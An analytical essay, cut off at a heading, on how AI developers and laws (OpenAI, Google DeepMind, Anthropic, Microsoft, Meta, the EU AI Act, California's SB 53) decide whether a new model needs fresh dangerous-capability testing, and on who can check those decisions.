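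GPT-6.1 Terra shows why a developer should not exempt its cheaper models from evaluation. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI found in October that the model met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, the highest level of danger the company defines, although it cost half as much to use as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Terra. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line programming tasks, the new Terra solved 50.3 per cent of the problems, compared with 21.5 per cent for the old one. OpenAI still recommended its larger models for the hardest coding work, so a policy of evaluating only the company's best model would have missed the new Terra.

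OpenAI documented this Terra in an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra system card and kept the protections it had built for Astra. This is a cautious way to use a comparison with a stronger model. If Terra is no more dangerous than Astra, Astra's safeguards should be enough for it, and if Terra is much weaker, they are only stricter than necessary. Anthropic gave Opus 5 lighter biology safeguards than Fable 5, which required the stronger claim that Opus 5 was sufficiently weaker in biology to justify them.

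The GPT-6.2 release in November also shows what a developer can learn by assessing related models separately. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol were both Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, but only Astra reached High in self-improvement. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that results got slightly worse on the easier set of biology tests and improved slightly on the harder set. He doubted that either model deserved a Critical rating in biology but was not confident. A single comparison of general capability would have missed both the difference between the models and the uneven biology results.

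### Google DeepMind's sixfold rule and what replaced it

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, with capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. The company aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic used the same time interval at the time, but a shorter compute interval.

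The table compares the compute intervals in the three companies' early policies. It uses the earlier example of effective compute growing ninefold a year, and shows how many checks would fall within a training run as effective compute rises a hundredfold.

| Policy | Interval | Time between checks at 9x growth a year | Checks during a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2x | 3.8 months | 6 |
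| Anthropic, 2023 | 4x | 7.6 months | 3 |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6x | 9.8 months | 2 |

A longer interval is safe only if the tests give earlier warning, so Google DeepMind planned to build a safety buffer into its evaluations. Anthropic's sixfold buffer would have left no margin here. At ninefold growth, the three-month criterion would usually have been met first, if fine-tuning continued throughout.

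Google DeepMind had moved to a qualitative test by the third version of its framework, in September 2025. The company assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

The two conditions cover different cases. If an updated Gemini model can now operate a web browser, that is a new capability even if its benchmark scores have not changed. If it goes from solving 40 per cent of a set of biology problems to 70 per cent, it has no new type of skill, but its performance has clearly risen. Using both conditions is better than using a compute ratio, which might miss the new ability to use a browser.

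Google DeepMind decides what counts as "meaningful" or "material". It is also unclear what happens when a smaller model is much better than its predecessor but weaker than a larger model the company has already assessed. The company could argue that the larger model's assessment covers the smaller one, which is often a good argument. But as with GPT-4.1, readers would need both models' scores in the relevant fields, not just a general statement that one is weaker.

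### What each kind of rule lets an outsider check

The rules fall into three types, although OpenAI's current framework combines a category with several judgments.

| Type of rule | Example | What an outsider needs to check it | What an outsider usually has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical ratio | OpenAI's 2x, Google DeepMind's 6x | Effective compute for both models, and the method used | Benchmark scores that suggest a rough gap |
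| Category | OpenAI's "every frontier model" | A definition of the category | The company's label, and whether it published an assessment |
| Qualitative judgment | Google DeepMind's "material" increase | The company's evidence and reasons | Whatever the company chooses to publish |

A ratio is in principle the easiest test to check, because two people with the same data should get the same answer, but companies have not published the data. GPT-4.1's critics could have applied the twofold rule if OpenAI had released effective-compute figures for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Without those figures, they could only point to coding scores.

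A category is vaguer but makes some omissions easier to see. Anyone could tell on the day of release that GPT-4.1 had no system card, and OpenAI had to explain why. Its explanation, that GPT-4.1 was not a "frontier" model, was hard to test because OpenAI also decides what "frontier" means. A published definition would help. For example, it could count a model as frontier if it beats all of the company's assessed models on at least one test in a risk-relevant domain.

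A qualitative judgment is the hardest to check and probably the best at handling unusual cases, such as a new tool that makes an old model dangerous. Its value to outsiders depends almost entirely on whether the company explains its decisions not to run a fresh evaluation. Outsiders learn very little from a statement that a new version shows no material increase, but a table of old and new scores by field would give them a basis for disagreeing.

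A simpler rule would be to run the automated tests on every release and publish the results. Nobody would have to decide in advance whether a model is "frontier" or its gain "substantial", and missing results would be obvious. Anthropic voluntarily did nearly this for Opus 4.1. The extra work should be modest for a company that has already built the tests, although it would still have to prepare a version of each model that doesn't refuse the questions. Expert trials would still need a trigger because they are too slow to repeat for every update.

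## When is a model compared with other developers' models, and what does the law compare?

Microsoft and Meta have both used the best models from any developer as a reference when deciding which of their own models need close testing. This saves a lot of work for a company that trails its rivals. But the reference keeps improving, so a model that would have counted as dangerous a year earlier can skip close testing. The EU AI Act combines this kind of comparison with a fixed threshold for training compute, while California's SB 53 uses only compute to define a frontier model.

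These rules can lead to different results for the same model. Suppose a company trains a model called Heron with 3 × 10²⁵ computing operations. Heron scores about ten points below the best models in reasoning, coding and mathematics. But it scores 60 per cent on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, where no other model scores above 50 per cent.

### Microsoft's screen on general skills

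Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), which has the same title as a document from OpenAI, divides testing into two stages. In the first, a "leading indicator assessment", staff run benchmarks of six general capabilities that Microsoft considers precursors of dangerous ones:

- general reasoning
- scientific and mathematical reasoning
- reasoning over long texts
- spatial understanding
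- autonomy, planning and tool use
- advanced software engineering

A model that shows "frontier capabilities" goes on to a deeper assessment, with serious elicitation and tests for dangerous skills such as helping to make weapons. In 2025, Microsoft defined frontier capabilities as a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one of the six, or performance beyond the frontier in most of them.

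Under that definition, a model that only equalled the best existing model in all six would not need the deeper assessment, even if the existing model was dangerous. A company that always stayed slightly behind its strongest rival would never have to do the deeper assessment.

Microsoft's process would not flag Heron either. Heron's virology skill might raise its scientific reasoning score a little, but it leads in none of the six fields. It might not even enter the first stage, which in 2025 covered models that were pre-trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or that Microsoft was expecting or trying to bring to the frontier.

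Microsoft's 2026 version applies the first stage to more models. That stage now covers any model subject to frontier-model requirements in laws such as those of the EU, California and New York, and any model that Microsoft fine-tunes with more than a third of the compute used for the base model. Heron would be included because of the EU law, but it would face benchmarks for the same six capabilities. The new version no longer defines "frontier capabilities", so staff have more room to send Heron on to deeper testing, but the text doesn't clearly require them to.

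Microsoft calls general benchmarks the most useful early indicator available and intends to replace them with more direct tests of dangerous capabilities as those tests mature. For Heron, even a short virology test would be more informative than all six general benchmarks.

The 2026 version also changed when Microsoft repeats its tests. Microsoft still screens models at least every six months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. The 2025 version also required a new deeper assessment every six months, but Microsoft now repeats that assessment only if a deployed model's risk profile changes materially, for example because customers can now fine-tune it.

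### Meta's definition of a frontier model

Meta's first Frontier AI Framework (2025) covered upcoming models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. It avoided the gap in Microsoft's definition by including models that only match the frontier. It did not make clear whether it would cover a model like Heron, which exceeds the frontier in one field and trails it elsewhere.

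Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced it in April 2026, mostly settles that question. A new or substantially modified model is now "Frontier AI" if it meets any of these criteria:

1. It is reasonably likely to be more capable in any one catastrophic-risk domain than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models.
2. It is reasonably likely to be at least as advanced as a model that Meta has already found could substantially contribute to a catastrophe without safeguards.
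3. Meta trained it with at least 10²⁶ operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

If Heron were Meta's model, it would meet the first criterion because of its lead in biology. The wording leaves some doubt about whether a model has to beat both Meta's own models and everyone else's, or only one of these groups. If beating Meta's own models is enough, the definition covers many models well behind the frontier.

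The first criterion still depends on a forecast, because someone at Meta has to suspect that Heron is unusually good at biology before the company has tested it thoroughly. Heron's general scores would give them no reason to suspect this.

Another part of Meta's process could help here. For each frontier model, staff choose a "reference class" of comparable models, including some from other developers, based on factors such as expected capabilities, compute and planned release. They test those models too, and the new model's performance against expectations can trigger further evaluation. If the models in Heron's class scored between 35 and 45 per cent in virology, a score of 60 would stand out. Similar models are a better comparison than the frontier because they show what a model of Heron's size should be able to do. However, the framework describes this process only for models that already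 count as frontier models.

### When rivals advance and the model stays the same

Comparing the same model with the external frontier can give a different answer each month. On the capability scale described earlier, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. At that rate, a model 0.1 units ahead of all others would lose its lead in roughly two months, even if its own capabilities stayed the same.

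This matters little for a model whose developer assessed it thoroughly while it was at the frontier, but it matters for later models of the same ability. When the EU published its code of practice in July 2025, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models. Anthropic had released Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people make weapons. A new model equal to Opus 4 would now be far behind the frontier. If its developer compared it only with the frontier, it could offer the model for download without deeper testing, and an amateur would get the same help with a weapon as from an unprotected Opus 4.

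A model does not become less useful to an attacker when another developer releases a stronger one. The danger may fall for other reasons, such as better screening of DNA orders.

Microsoft's choice of benchmarks adds to this effect. The company uses only tests on which the best models typically score below 70 per cent, which is a good way to avoid saturated tests. But as models improve, it has to switch to harder tests, so the same model will tend to score lower each year.

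It is also unclear whether the frontier includes models with restricted access, such as Mythos Preview when it was first released. If it does, another company could release a slightly weaker model to everyone and still be behind the frontier, even though the public had never had access to one as capable. Neither Microsoft's 2025 definition nor Meta's 2026 definition covers this case.

A reasonable argument for looking at the frontier anyway is that the strongest models have abilities nobody has seen before, so testing them is more likely to reveal something new. A company whose models are two years behind can also learn from what happened when others released similar ones, especially if someone tested those earlier models and published the results.

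Meta's second criterion seems to be the best solution in these policies because it refers to a model already found dangerous. If Meta had made that finding about a model like Opus 4, any later model of equal ability would be covered, even if the frontier had moved far beyond it. The criterion works only for models that Meta itself has judged, so Meta would need to test its rivals' strongest models as well as its own.

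### Arguing that rivals already impose the risk

A developer can also compare its model with other companies' models after assessing its own. It might accept that its model could help someone make a weapon, but argue that releasing it adds little risk because an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic calls this a marginal risk analysis. Unlike a screening comparison, which helps a developer decide whether to look for danger, this analysis may lead it to release a model despite having found some.

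Such an argument can be correct for each company and still lead to a bad result. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models without safeguards, and any one of the models would give an attacker enough help. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change almost nothing. But if all five withdrew their models, the attacker would lose that help.

Anthropic cites a similar collective action problem to explain why it no longer promises to limit absolute risk regardless of what others do. It argues that if one careful developer paused, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Both points can be true, which is why Anthropic thinks third parties should govern all frontier developers.

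Version 3.4 of its policy attaches conditions to the argument. They apply if Anthropic finds that the risk from such AI systems across the industry is high in absolute terms, and justifies going ahead partly by its small contribution to that risk. Its Risk Report then has to cover:

- how its present and future capabilities and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors
- how that comparison affected the risk assessment
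- any benefits of keeping its existing models or of advancing the frontier
- what it has done to make the public aware of the risks and to encourage regulation

If the argument plays a "major role" in the decision, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report. Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve it without them. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when it considers the absolute risk from a model significant, even if its own contribution is small.

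These conditions are useful, but the policy does not specify when an argument that is "partly" responsible for a decision becomes a major one. The executives who want to go ahead would probably be the first to decide that.

Anthropic has also made some commitments that depend on what its competitors do. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match such a model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match those measures or delay until it can.

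OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has a narrower clause. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that field. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. If the other developer has hardly any safeguards, OpenAI could meet that last condition with very modest ones. The condition about overall risk therefore constrains OpenAI most, but it is also the hardest to verify.

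In a deeper assessment, Microsoft's staff consider how much a model adds to tools and information already available, including models that anyone can download. They can take this into account when they assign a risk level. If a better open model is released, Microsoft's next model could therefore get a lower risk level than it would if assessed on its own.

Meta has moved in the other direction. In 2025, it put a model in its top risk category only if the model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, which is hard to say of a model when several others are equally capable. The main standard is now whether the model could "substantially contribute" to one. Meta also considers only outcomes that are "net new". To decide this, it used to ask whether someone could already cause the harm with existing tools and resources, which could include other AI models. It now asks whether they could do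 so without general-purpose AI, so the baseline doesn't change when a rival releases a model.

Meta has not made the change throughout its framework, though. The glossary still describes uplift studies in which the control group can use "existing AI models". As those models improve, a given new model will appear to add less uplift.

### The EU AI Act's definition

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including assessing and reducing those risks. A model has this status if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission, only a small number of providers have these duties.

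On its own, this definition would have a reference point that moves as better models appear, like Microsoft's. But the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can amend this threshold, but it does not change when a better model appears. As companies train larger models, more and more of the models above it will be well behind the frontier.

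Heron is above the threshold, so the Act presumes that it is a systemic-risk model. Its provider may argue that it is an exception, and could cite the ten-point gap in reasoning, coding and mathematics. The Commission could answer that Heron exceeds every other model in virology. The definition does not specify whether leading in one field is enough, but it would be strange to exempt a model from a law on severe risks because it is weaker at mathematics.

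### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code. The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The provider of such a model can skip the independent external evaluation that the Code otherwise requires, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The provider also need not publish summaries of its safety framework and model report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

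The Code has conditions for both models. The reference has to be a safe one, which means roughly the following:

1. It has normally been through the Code's full risk assessment, with an acceptable result.
2. The provider knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, behavioural tendencies and safeguards, and about the tools and access it has. The Code assumes this for the provider's own models, and for others if the provider has all the necessary information, including the model's parameters.
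3. There is no other good reason to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

1. The provider foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm in question.
2. It scores no higher than the reference on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks that are quick to run, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
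3. The provider knows of no difference between the models, for example in their tools or safeguards, that is likely to increase the risk.

If the provider is missing information about the reference or its measurements are uncertain, it has to allow a wider margin of safety.

A provider must know the reference model well, which rules out most comparisons with rivals' models. OpenAI could hardly use a Claude model, because Anthropic does not share its parameters or architectural details. The reference will therefore usually be the provider's own earlier model or one that anyone can download. The Code resembles Anthropic's old test more than Microsoft's in this respect, but it is stricter about the size of the gain. It allows only minor improvements, while Anthropic allowed almost a fourfold increase in effective compute. A model that benefited from the relaxed duties would presumably not count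 as having been through the full process, so a provider should not be able to keep avoiding that process through a series of small gains.

The Code makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk. Suppose Heron's provider has an older model that went through the full assessment. Heron might be similarly safe in cybersecurity if it scores no higher there, but fail the second condition in biology because of its virology score. It would still need outside evaluation for biological risks.

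This result depends on the provider including a virology test among the "relevant" benchmarks. If it used only a general biology quiz, Heron might look no better than its predecessor. The third condition would not help much, because it covers only known differences and nobody would know about this one.

The Code also has a simpler comparison for security. Its commitment to protect a model from theft does not apply if the model is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, on the reasoning that a thief would gain nothing. But somebody who wanted help with a virus would have good reason to steal Heron, even though it may well be inferior overall to the best open model. The provider should therefore compare the models in each dangerous field before relying on this exemption.

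### California's rule for modified models

The California Legislature's *SB 53*, which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. The definition does not depend on other developers' progress. Heron took less than a third of that compute, so its virology score creates no duties under this law. The law firm Orrick warns in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that the thresholds may not keep pace with changes in how companies train AI. Heron is an example of this risk, since its developer reached a dangerous skill with less compute than the law's threshold.

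SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does contain a comparison of sorts. The risk has to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, notes that the definition excludes risks from publicly accessible information. The exclusion applies only if the information is available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the class of general AI models to which frontier models belong. A developer therefore cannot use the exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer, although that would be the natural argument in a marginal risk analysis.

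SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially", and it does not require developers to compare two models anywhere else. Suppose the developer had trained Heron with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to make it a frontier model, and later fine-tuned it on virology papers using an additional 0.1 per cent of that compute. The modification would be trivial in terms of compute, but it could be the most important change to the model's capabilities since its release.

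Meta's framework suggests how a developer might interpret the phrase. Meta promises a new report on an updated model if the update used substantially more compute than the last version with a published report, if the model has crossed a risk threshold, or if changes materially increase its capabilities in a risk-relevant domain. Such changes can include new tools and new types of input. A model with smaller modifications keeps the original model's risk rating and gets at least equivalent safeguards. On this reading, the larger Heron would need a new report after its virology training, as long as someone had measured the gain.

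The report's contents would depend on the company's annual revenue. Every frontier developer must describe details such as the model's intended uses, its types of output and any general restrictions on its use. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A smaller company could fine-tune the larger Heron on virology papers and publish the required report without mentioning biological weapons.

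## Who makes the determination, and who can check it?

At Anthropic, staff compare the models, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the larger risk judgments. Outsiders can examine those larger judgments much better than they could in 2024. A finding that a new model needs no further assessment still gets far less scrutiny, and most of the existing checks weren't designed to cover it.

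### From test results to signature

Anthropic's 2025 policy set out a path for any model that needed a comprehensive assessment, such as Claude Opus 4.5:

1. Staff compiled a Capability Report containing the test results, an argument that the model was far enough below each threshold, and recommendations on deployment.
2. Internal teams and outside experts commented on the report.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the argument was good enough and whether to deploy the model.
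4. If they chose to deploy, they shared the decision, the report and the comments with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead.
5. Anthropic published a summary of the report on deployment.

The comments had limited influence on decisions because they were generally meant to improve later assessments. The two executives were likely to seek comments before a decision only when it involved "high-stakes issues". The board and the Trust received the report but had no vote on it.

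A model below the "notably more capable" threshold skipped this entire process. The policy did not name anyone to make that finding, and it did not require a report on the finding or notice to the board. It also did not explicitly require staff to report each negative finding to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who could have ordered an assessment anyway. In practice, the officer probably heard about most of them, since the job included approving relevant deployment decisions.

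The required public record was just as limited. Anthropic promised to release "key information" about its evaluations, but the reports it listed came from full assessments. It also had to publish model cards for significant new models, but these didn't have to include the comparison. Anthropic did more than the policy clearly required when it stated its negative finding on Opus 4.1 and published scores with it.

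### What the 2026 policy adds

Under version 3.4, Anthropic's subject experts draft each Risk Report and colleagues look for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then receive the draft and the criticism together. That is better than the 2025 procedure, in which much of the criticism could arrive after the decision. But the board and the Trust, which used to see the report before deployment, now normally see it promptly after the executives approve it.

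More employees can also check the reasoning. At least 200 must receive the final report without redactions, and all staff with regular clearance get a lightly redacted version. Since April 2026, the Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report and approves the choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly on training and capability tests.

These procedures apply to Risk Reports. The policy sets out none for finding that a new model is not "significantly more capable", and uses only the words "we determine". The decision probably falls to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes judgment calls on what the policy means. In each Risk Report, Anthropic must also review whether its decisions to start using certain models internally since the last report still seem reasonable. It does not have to do the same for models it released publicly without an off-cycle analysis, though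 such a review would be easy to add.

The system cards partly make up for this. The Opus 5 card, for example, included scores alongside the comparison. But Anthropic could stop explaining its negative findings without breaking any rule.

### The same company builds, measures and judges

A developer earns money from releasing a model early, and it also chooses the benchmarks, runs them and interprets the results. This can bias the outcome even if nobody cheats. Suppose a model's true gain is exactly at the fourfold threshold, and the staff have three reasonable ways to estimate it, each equally likely to come out too high or too low. If the errors are independent, there is an 87.5 per cent chance that at least one estimate falls below the threshold. A team due to launch in two weeks could sincerely prefer that estimate.

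The problem is similar for rules without numbers. OpenAI decided what "frontier model" meant and also whether GPT-4.1 was one.

Companies also have an incentive to emphasize a new model's improvements when they market it, which gives outsiders a crude check on the safety determination. If a company tells customers that a model is a great leap in coding but calls it a minor update in its safety documents, people will notice. This check doesn't help much with virology or sabotage, because companies don't advertise those capabilities.

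One of developers' two main arguments for making the determination themselves is that only they have the necessary information, including intermediate versions of a model, training data and the results of unreleased models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. An outsider would need some of this information to calculate a gain in effective compute.

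There is evidence that inside information changes estimates of AI progress. Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that people who see only Anthropic's public models can argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. He says that argument no longer works when recent internal models are included, and the estimated speed-up rises from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

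Developers often test more than their rules require, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.1. That is to their credit, but a company chooses which extra tests to run and can drop them when it is in a hurry. An outside judge would need access to the developer's information, but that is not a reason for the company to be the only judge.

### The dispute over "routinely"

Soon after version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy came out in October 2024, a critic and an Anthropic employee argued online about how often the company had promised to test its models. Anthropic had written that it would "routinely" test them, starting with a preliminary assessment. The critic thought "routinely" was too vague and wanted a commitment to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. The employee, who had worked on the update, was puzzled because he thought the policy already included that commitment.

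Another participant pointed out that the new rule seemed to govern when a full assessment starts, while the old one had implied a deadline for finishing it. Such a deadline is awkward when nobody knows how long the tests will take, so the change was reasonable, but it meant that Anthropic could not quite claim to complete an assessment every six months. The critic then agreed that Anthropic surely intended to wait no longer than six months, but still complained that the wording made it hard to tell other people exactly what the company had committed to.

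The text supports the employee's view of the trigger and the critic's view of the deadline. If Anthropic finished a full assessment on 1 January, the six-month criterion made the next one due around 1 July, regardless of benchmark results. If the company met its one-month target, it would have finished that assessment by early August.

But every step had a qualifier. Staff would do preliminary assessments "as needed", and the month applied only "ideally". If nobody checked the calendar until September, Anthropic would have missed its target without clearly breaking a promise. Anthropic could simply have written that a full assessment must begin within six months of the last one.

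Anthropic's policy said that where the text was unintentionally ambiguous, the company would follow the judgment of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive and try to clarify the wording in the next update. Seven months later, version 2.2 still contained the word "routinely." The dispute matters much less now that Risk Reports have a fixed schedule, but "significantly more capable" leaves more to the same people's judgment than "routinely" did.

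### Checks inside the company

Anthropic's employees can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously. In 2025 these reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and staff could take complaints about the officer to the board. Staff now have a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. The board also gets quarterly updates on all reports, including unfounded ones.

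This process could have caught a missed six-month deadline, since an employee would only have needed to compare two dates. It works less well for the 2026 standard. If an employee thinks a new model is "significantly" better than the old ones and the officer doesn't, the employee can report the disagreement, but there is no obvious breach.

Roughly once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The reviewer looks at "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so they could confirm that staff compared two models before a release, but not whether the gain was threefold or fivefold. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 policy commits Anthropic to publishing the reviewer's findings.

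### Outside review of Risk Reports

An external review of a Risk Report is compulsory only if two conditions hold. The report must cover a model that Anthropic concludes is "highly capable" or past the threshold for automated AI research, and the redactions must be so extensive that readers of the public version can't meaningfully judge the conclusions. Otherwise, a review happens if the Trust requests one or Anthropic volunteers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* says the Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report and recommends that the Trust request one next time.

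Anthropic has volunteered for outside review several times. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave METR a version of its February 2026 report with five passages that were withheld from the public, a draft of its own internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the second. These reviews therefore take place while the company can still change its text, which makes them more useful than reviews of a finished document.

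The most important results so far came out on 5 November 2026, when METR published its review of the August report and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which it had seen extensive internal data. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR estimated that the pace had doubled from a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

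Readers can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

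In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster and so increase the risks that worried METR. The argument is serious, but it is also convenient for a company preparing to list on the stock market. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report on where Anthropic stands in relation to its policy.

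Five days later, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on its overall pace rather than on any one model. This may affect the next external review. If no single model has crossed the threshold, Anthropic could argue that it has no "highly capable" model and that outside review remains optional. That would be strange, because the policy uses the threshold to define such models.

These reviews cover the screening decision only indirectly. METR examined the pace of Anthropic's research and Anthropic's case about a group of models, some of which may serve as references for later models. It did not check the individual comparisons between models.

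### Testing before release

Outside testers also examine some models before release. METR had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and tested it on five tasks, including one on speeding up the training of a small language model (METR, 2026). METR received no payment. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The aim was to gather evidence about automated research, and METR stated that it did not intend to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

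The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has also tested Anthropic's models, including the one behind Mythos 5.2. Its tests could show that a model is far more dangerous than the company's comparison suggested. But when a developer decides which models to send, whether a model gets outside testing may depend on the same judgment that the testing would need to check. Opus 4.1, for example, received neither the full assessment nor pre-release testing by Anthropic's government partners.

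### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026). Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

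| Level | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | Without approval, apart from redactions that the evaluator can publicly challenge | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report. Anthropic has relied heavily on comparisons between models in this field. It can block publication, but said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader rights afterwards.

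Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to accountants' standards of independence.

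The comparison with banks seems too generous, because a bank supervisor has legal authority and a bank can't choose a different one. Anthropic and OpenAI select their own evaluators, and Reuters reported, in a story carried by CNA, that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic later became more open in the negotiations, and it cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or Anthropic's practices.

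For the screening decision, though, access may matter more than authority. The main obstacle has been that outsiders couldn't see the figures, and the embedded team should be able to look at a comparison while staff are still working on it. It could ask for scores in each risk-relevant domain and publish an objection if Anthropic ignored a large gain in one of them. But the team has six people and a lot to examine, so it could easily leave out a model that the company considers unremarkable. The November reports don't show whether the team will check these comparisons, because McCandlish described that work as separate from the embedded programme.

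### Audits required by law

From 2028, Illinois will require annual audits, which companies can't cancel. How much the audits reveal about screening will depend on what developers write down. An auditor can recalculate a ratio if the company has kept the data, but will have almost nothing to check if the standard is "significantly more capable" and the company has kept no record of its reasoning.

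A one-page record of each negative finding would help a great deal. It could name the reference model and the person who made the decision, give both models' scores in each dangerous field, and include any objections from staff. An auditor or embedded evaluator could then pick a few of the cleared models at random and have someone assess them fully. If a developer had cleared ten models, one of them wrongly, a sample of three would have a 30 per cent chance of including the mistake. That chance is low, but at present a wrongly cleared model may never get a full assessment.

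## How well does general performance predict dangerous capability?

Across many models, general performance predicts dangerous capability well. Models with higher general scores usually have more weapons knowledge and are better at hacking. The relationship is much weaker when comparing two models with similar scores, as screening has to do. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, seems to have improved far more in cybersecurity than in general performance.

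### One factor behind most scores

Researchers often study this question with principal component analysis, which treats each model as a point on a chart with one axis for each benchmark. The analysis finds the straight line along which the points are most spread out. This line is the first component, and a model's position on it is a weighted sum of its benchmark scores. The second component is the line at right angles to the first that captures as much of the remaining spread as possible, and so on. If the first component accounts for 80 per cent of the total spread, or variance, a single number per model captures most of the differences between the models' scores.

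The size of that share depends on how closely the benchmarks agree. If *b* benchmarks have equal variance and each pair has a correlation of *r*, the first component's share is

(1 + (*b* − 1) × *r*) / *b*

The share would be 12.5 per cent if the eight benchmarks were unrelated, and 100 per cent if they all ranked and spaced the models identically.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed 77 base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, from 21 families. The eight benchmarks included tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The first principal component explained nearly 80 per cent of the variance in scores, and the first three together explained about 97 per cent. The second gave most weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflected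 programming. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, which supports the idea behind effective compute.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found much the same with 12 benchmarks. The first component explained 78.3 per cent of the variance among 27 base models and 70.8 per cent among 26 chat models. For the chat models, the average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.675, which gives a share of about 70 per cent under the formula.

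### Does dangerous capability follow the general score?

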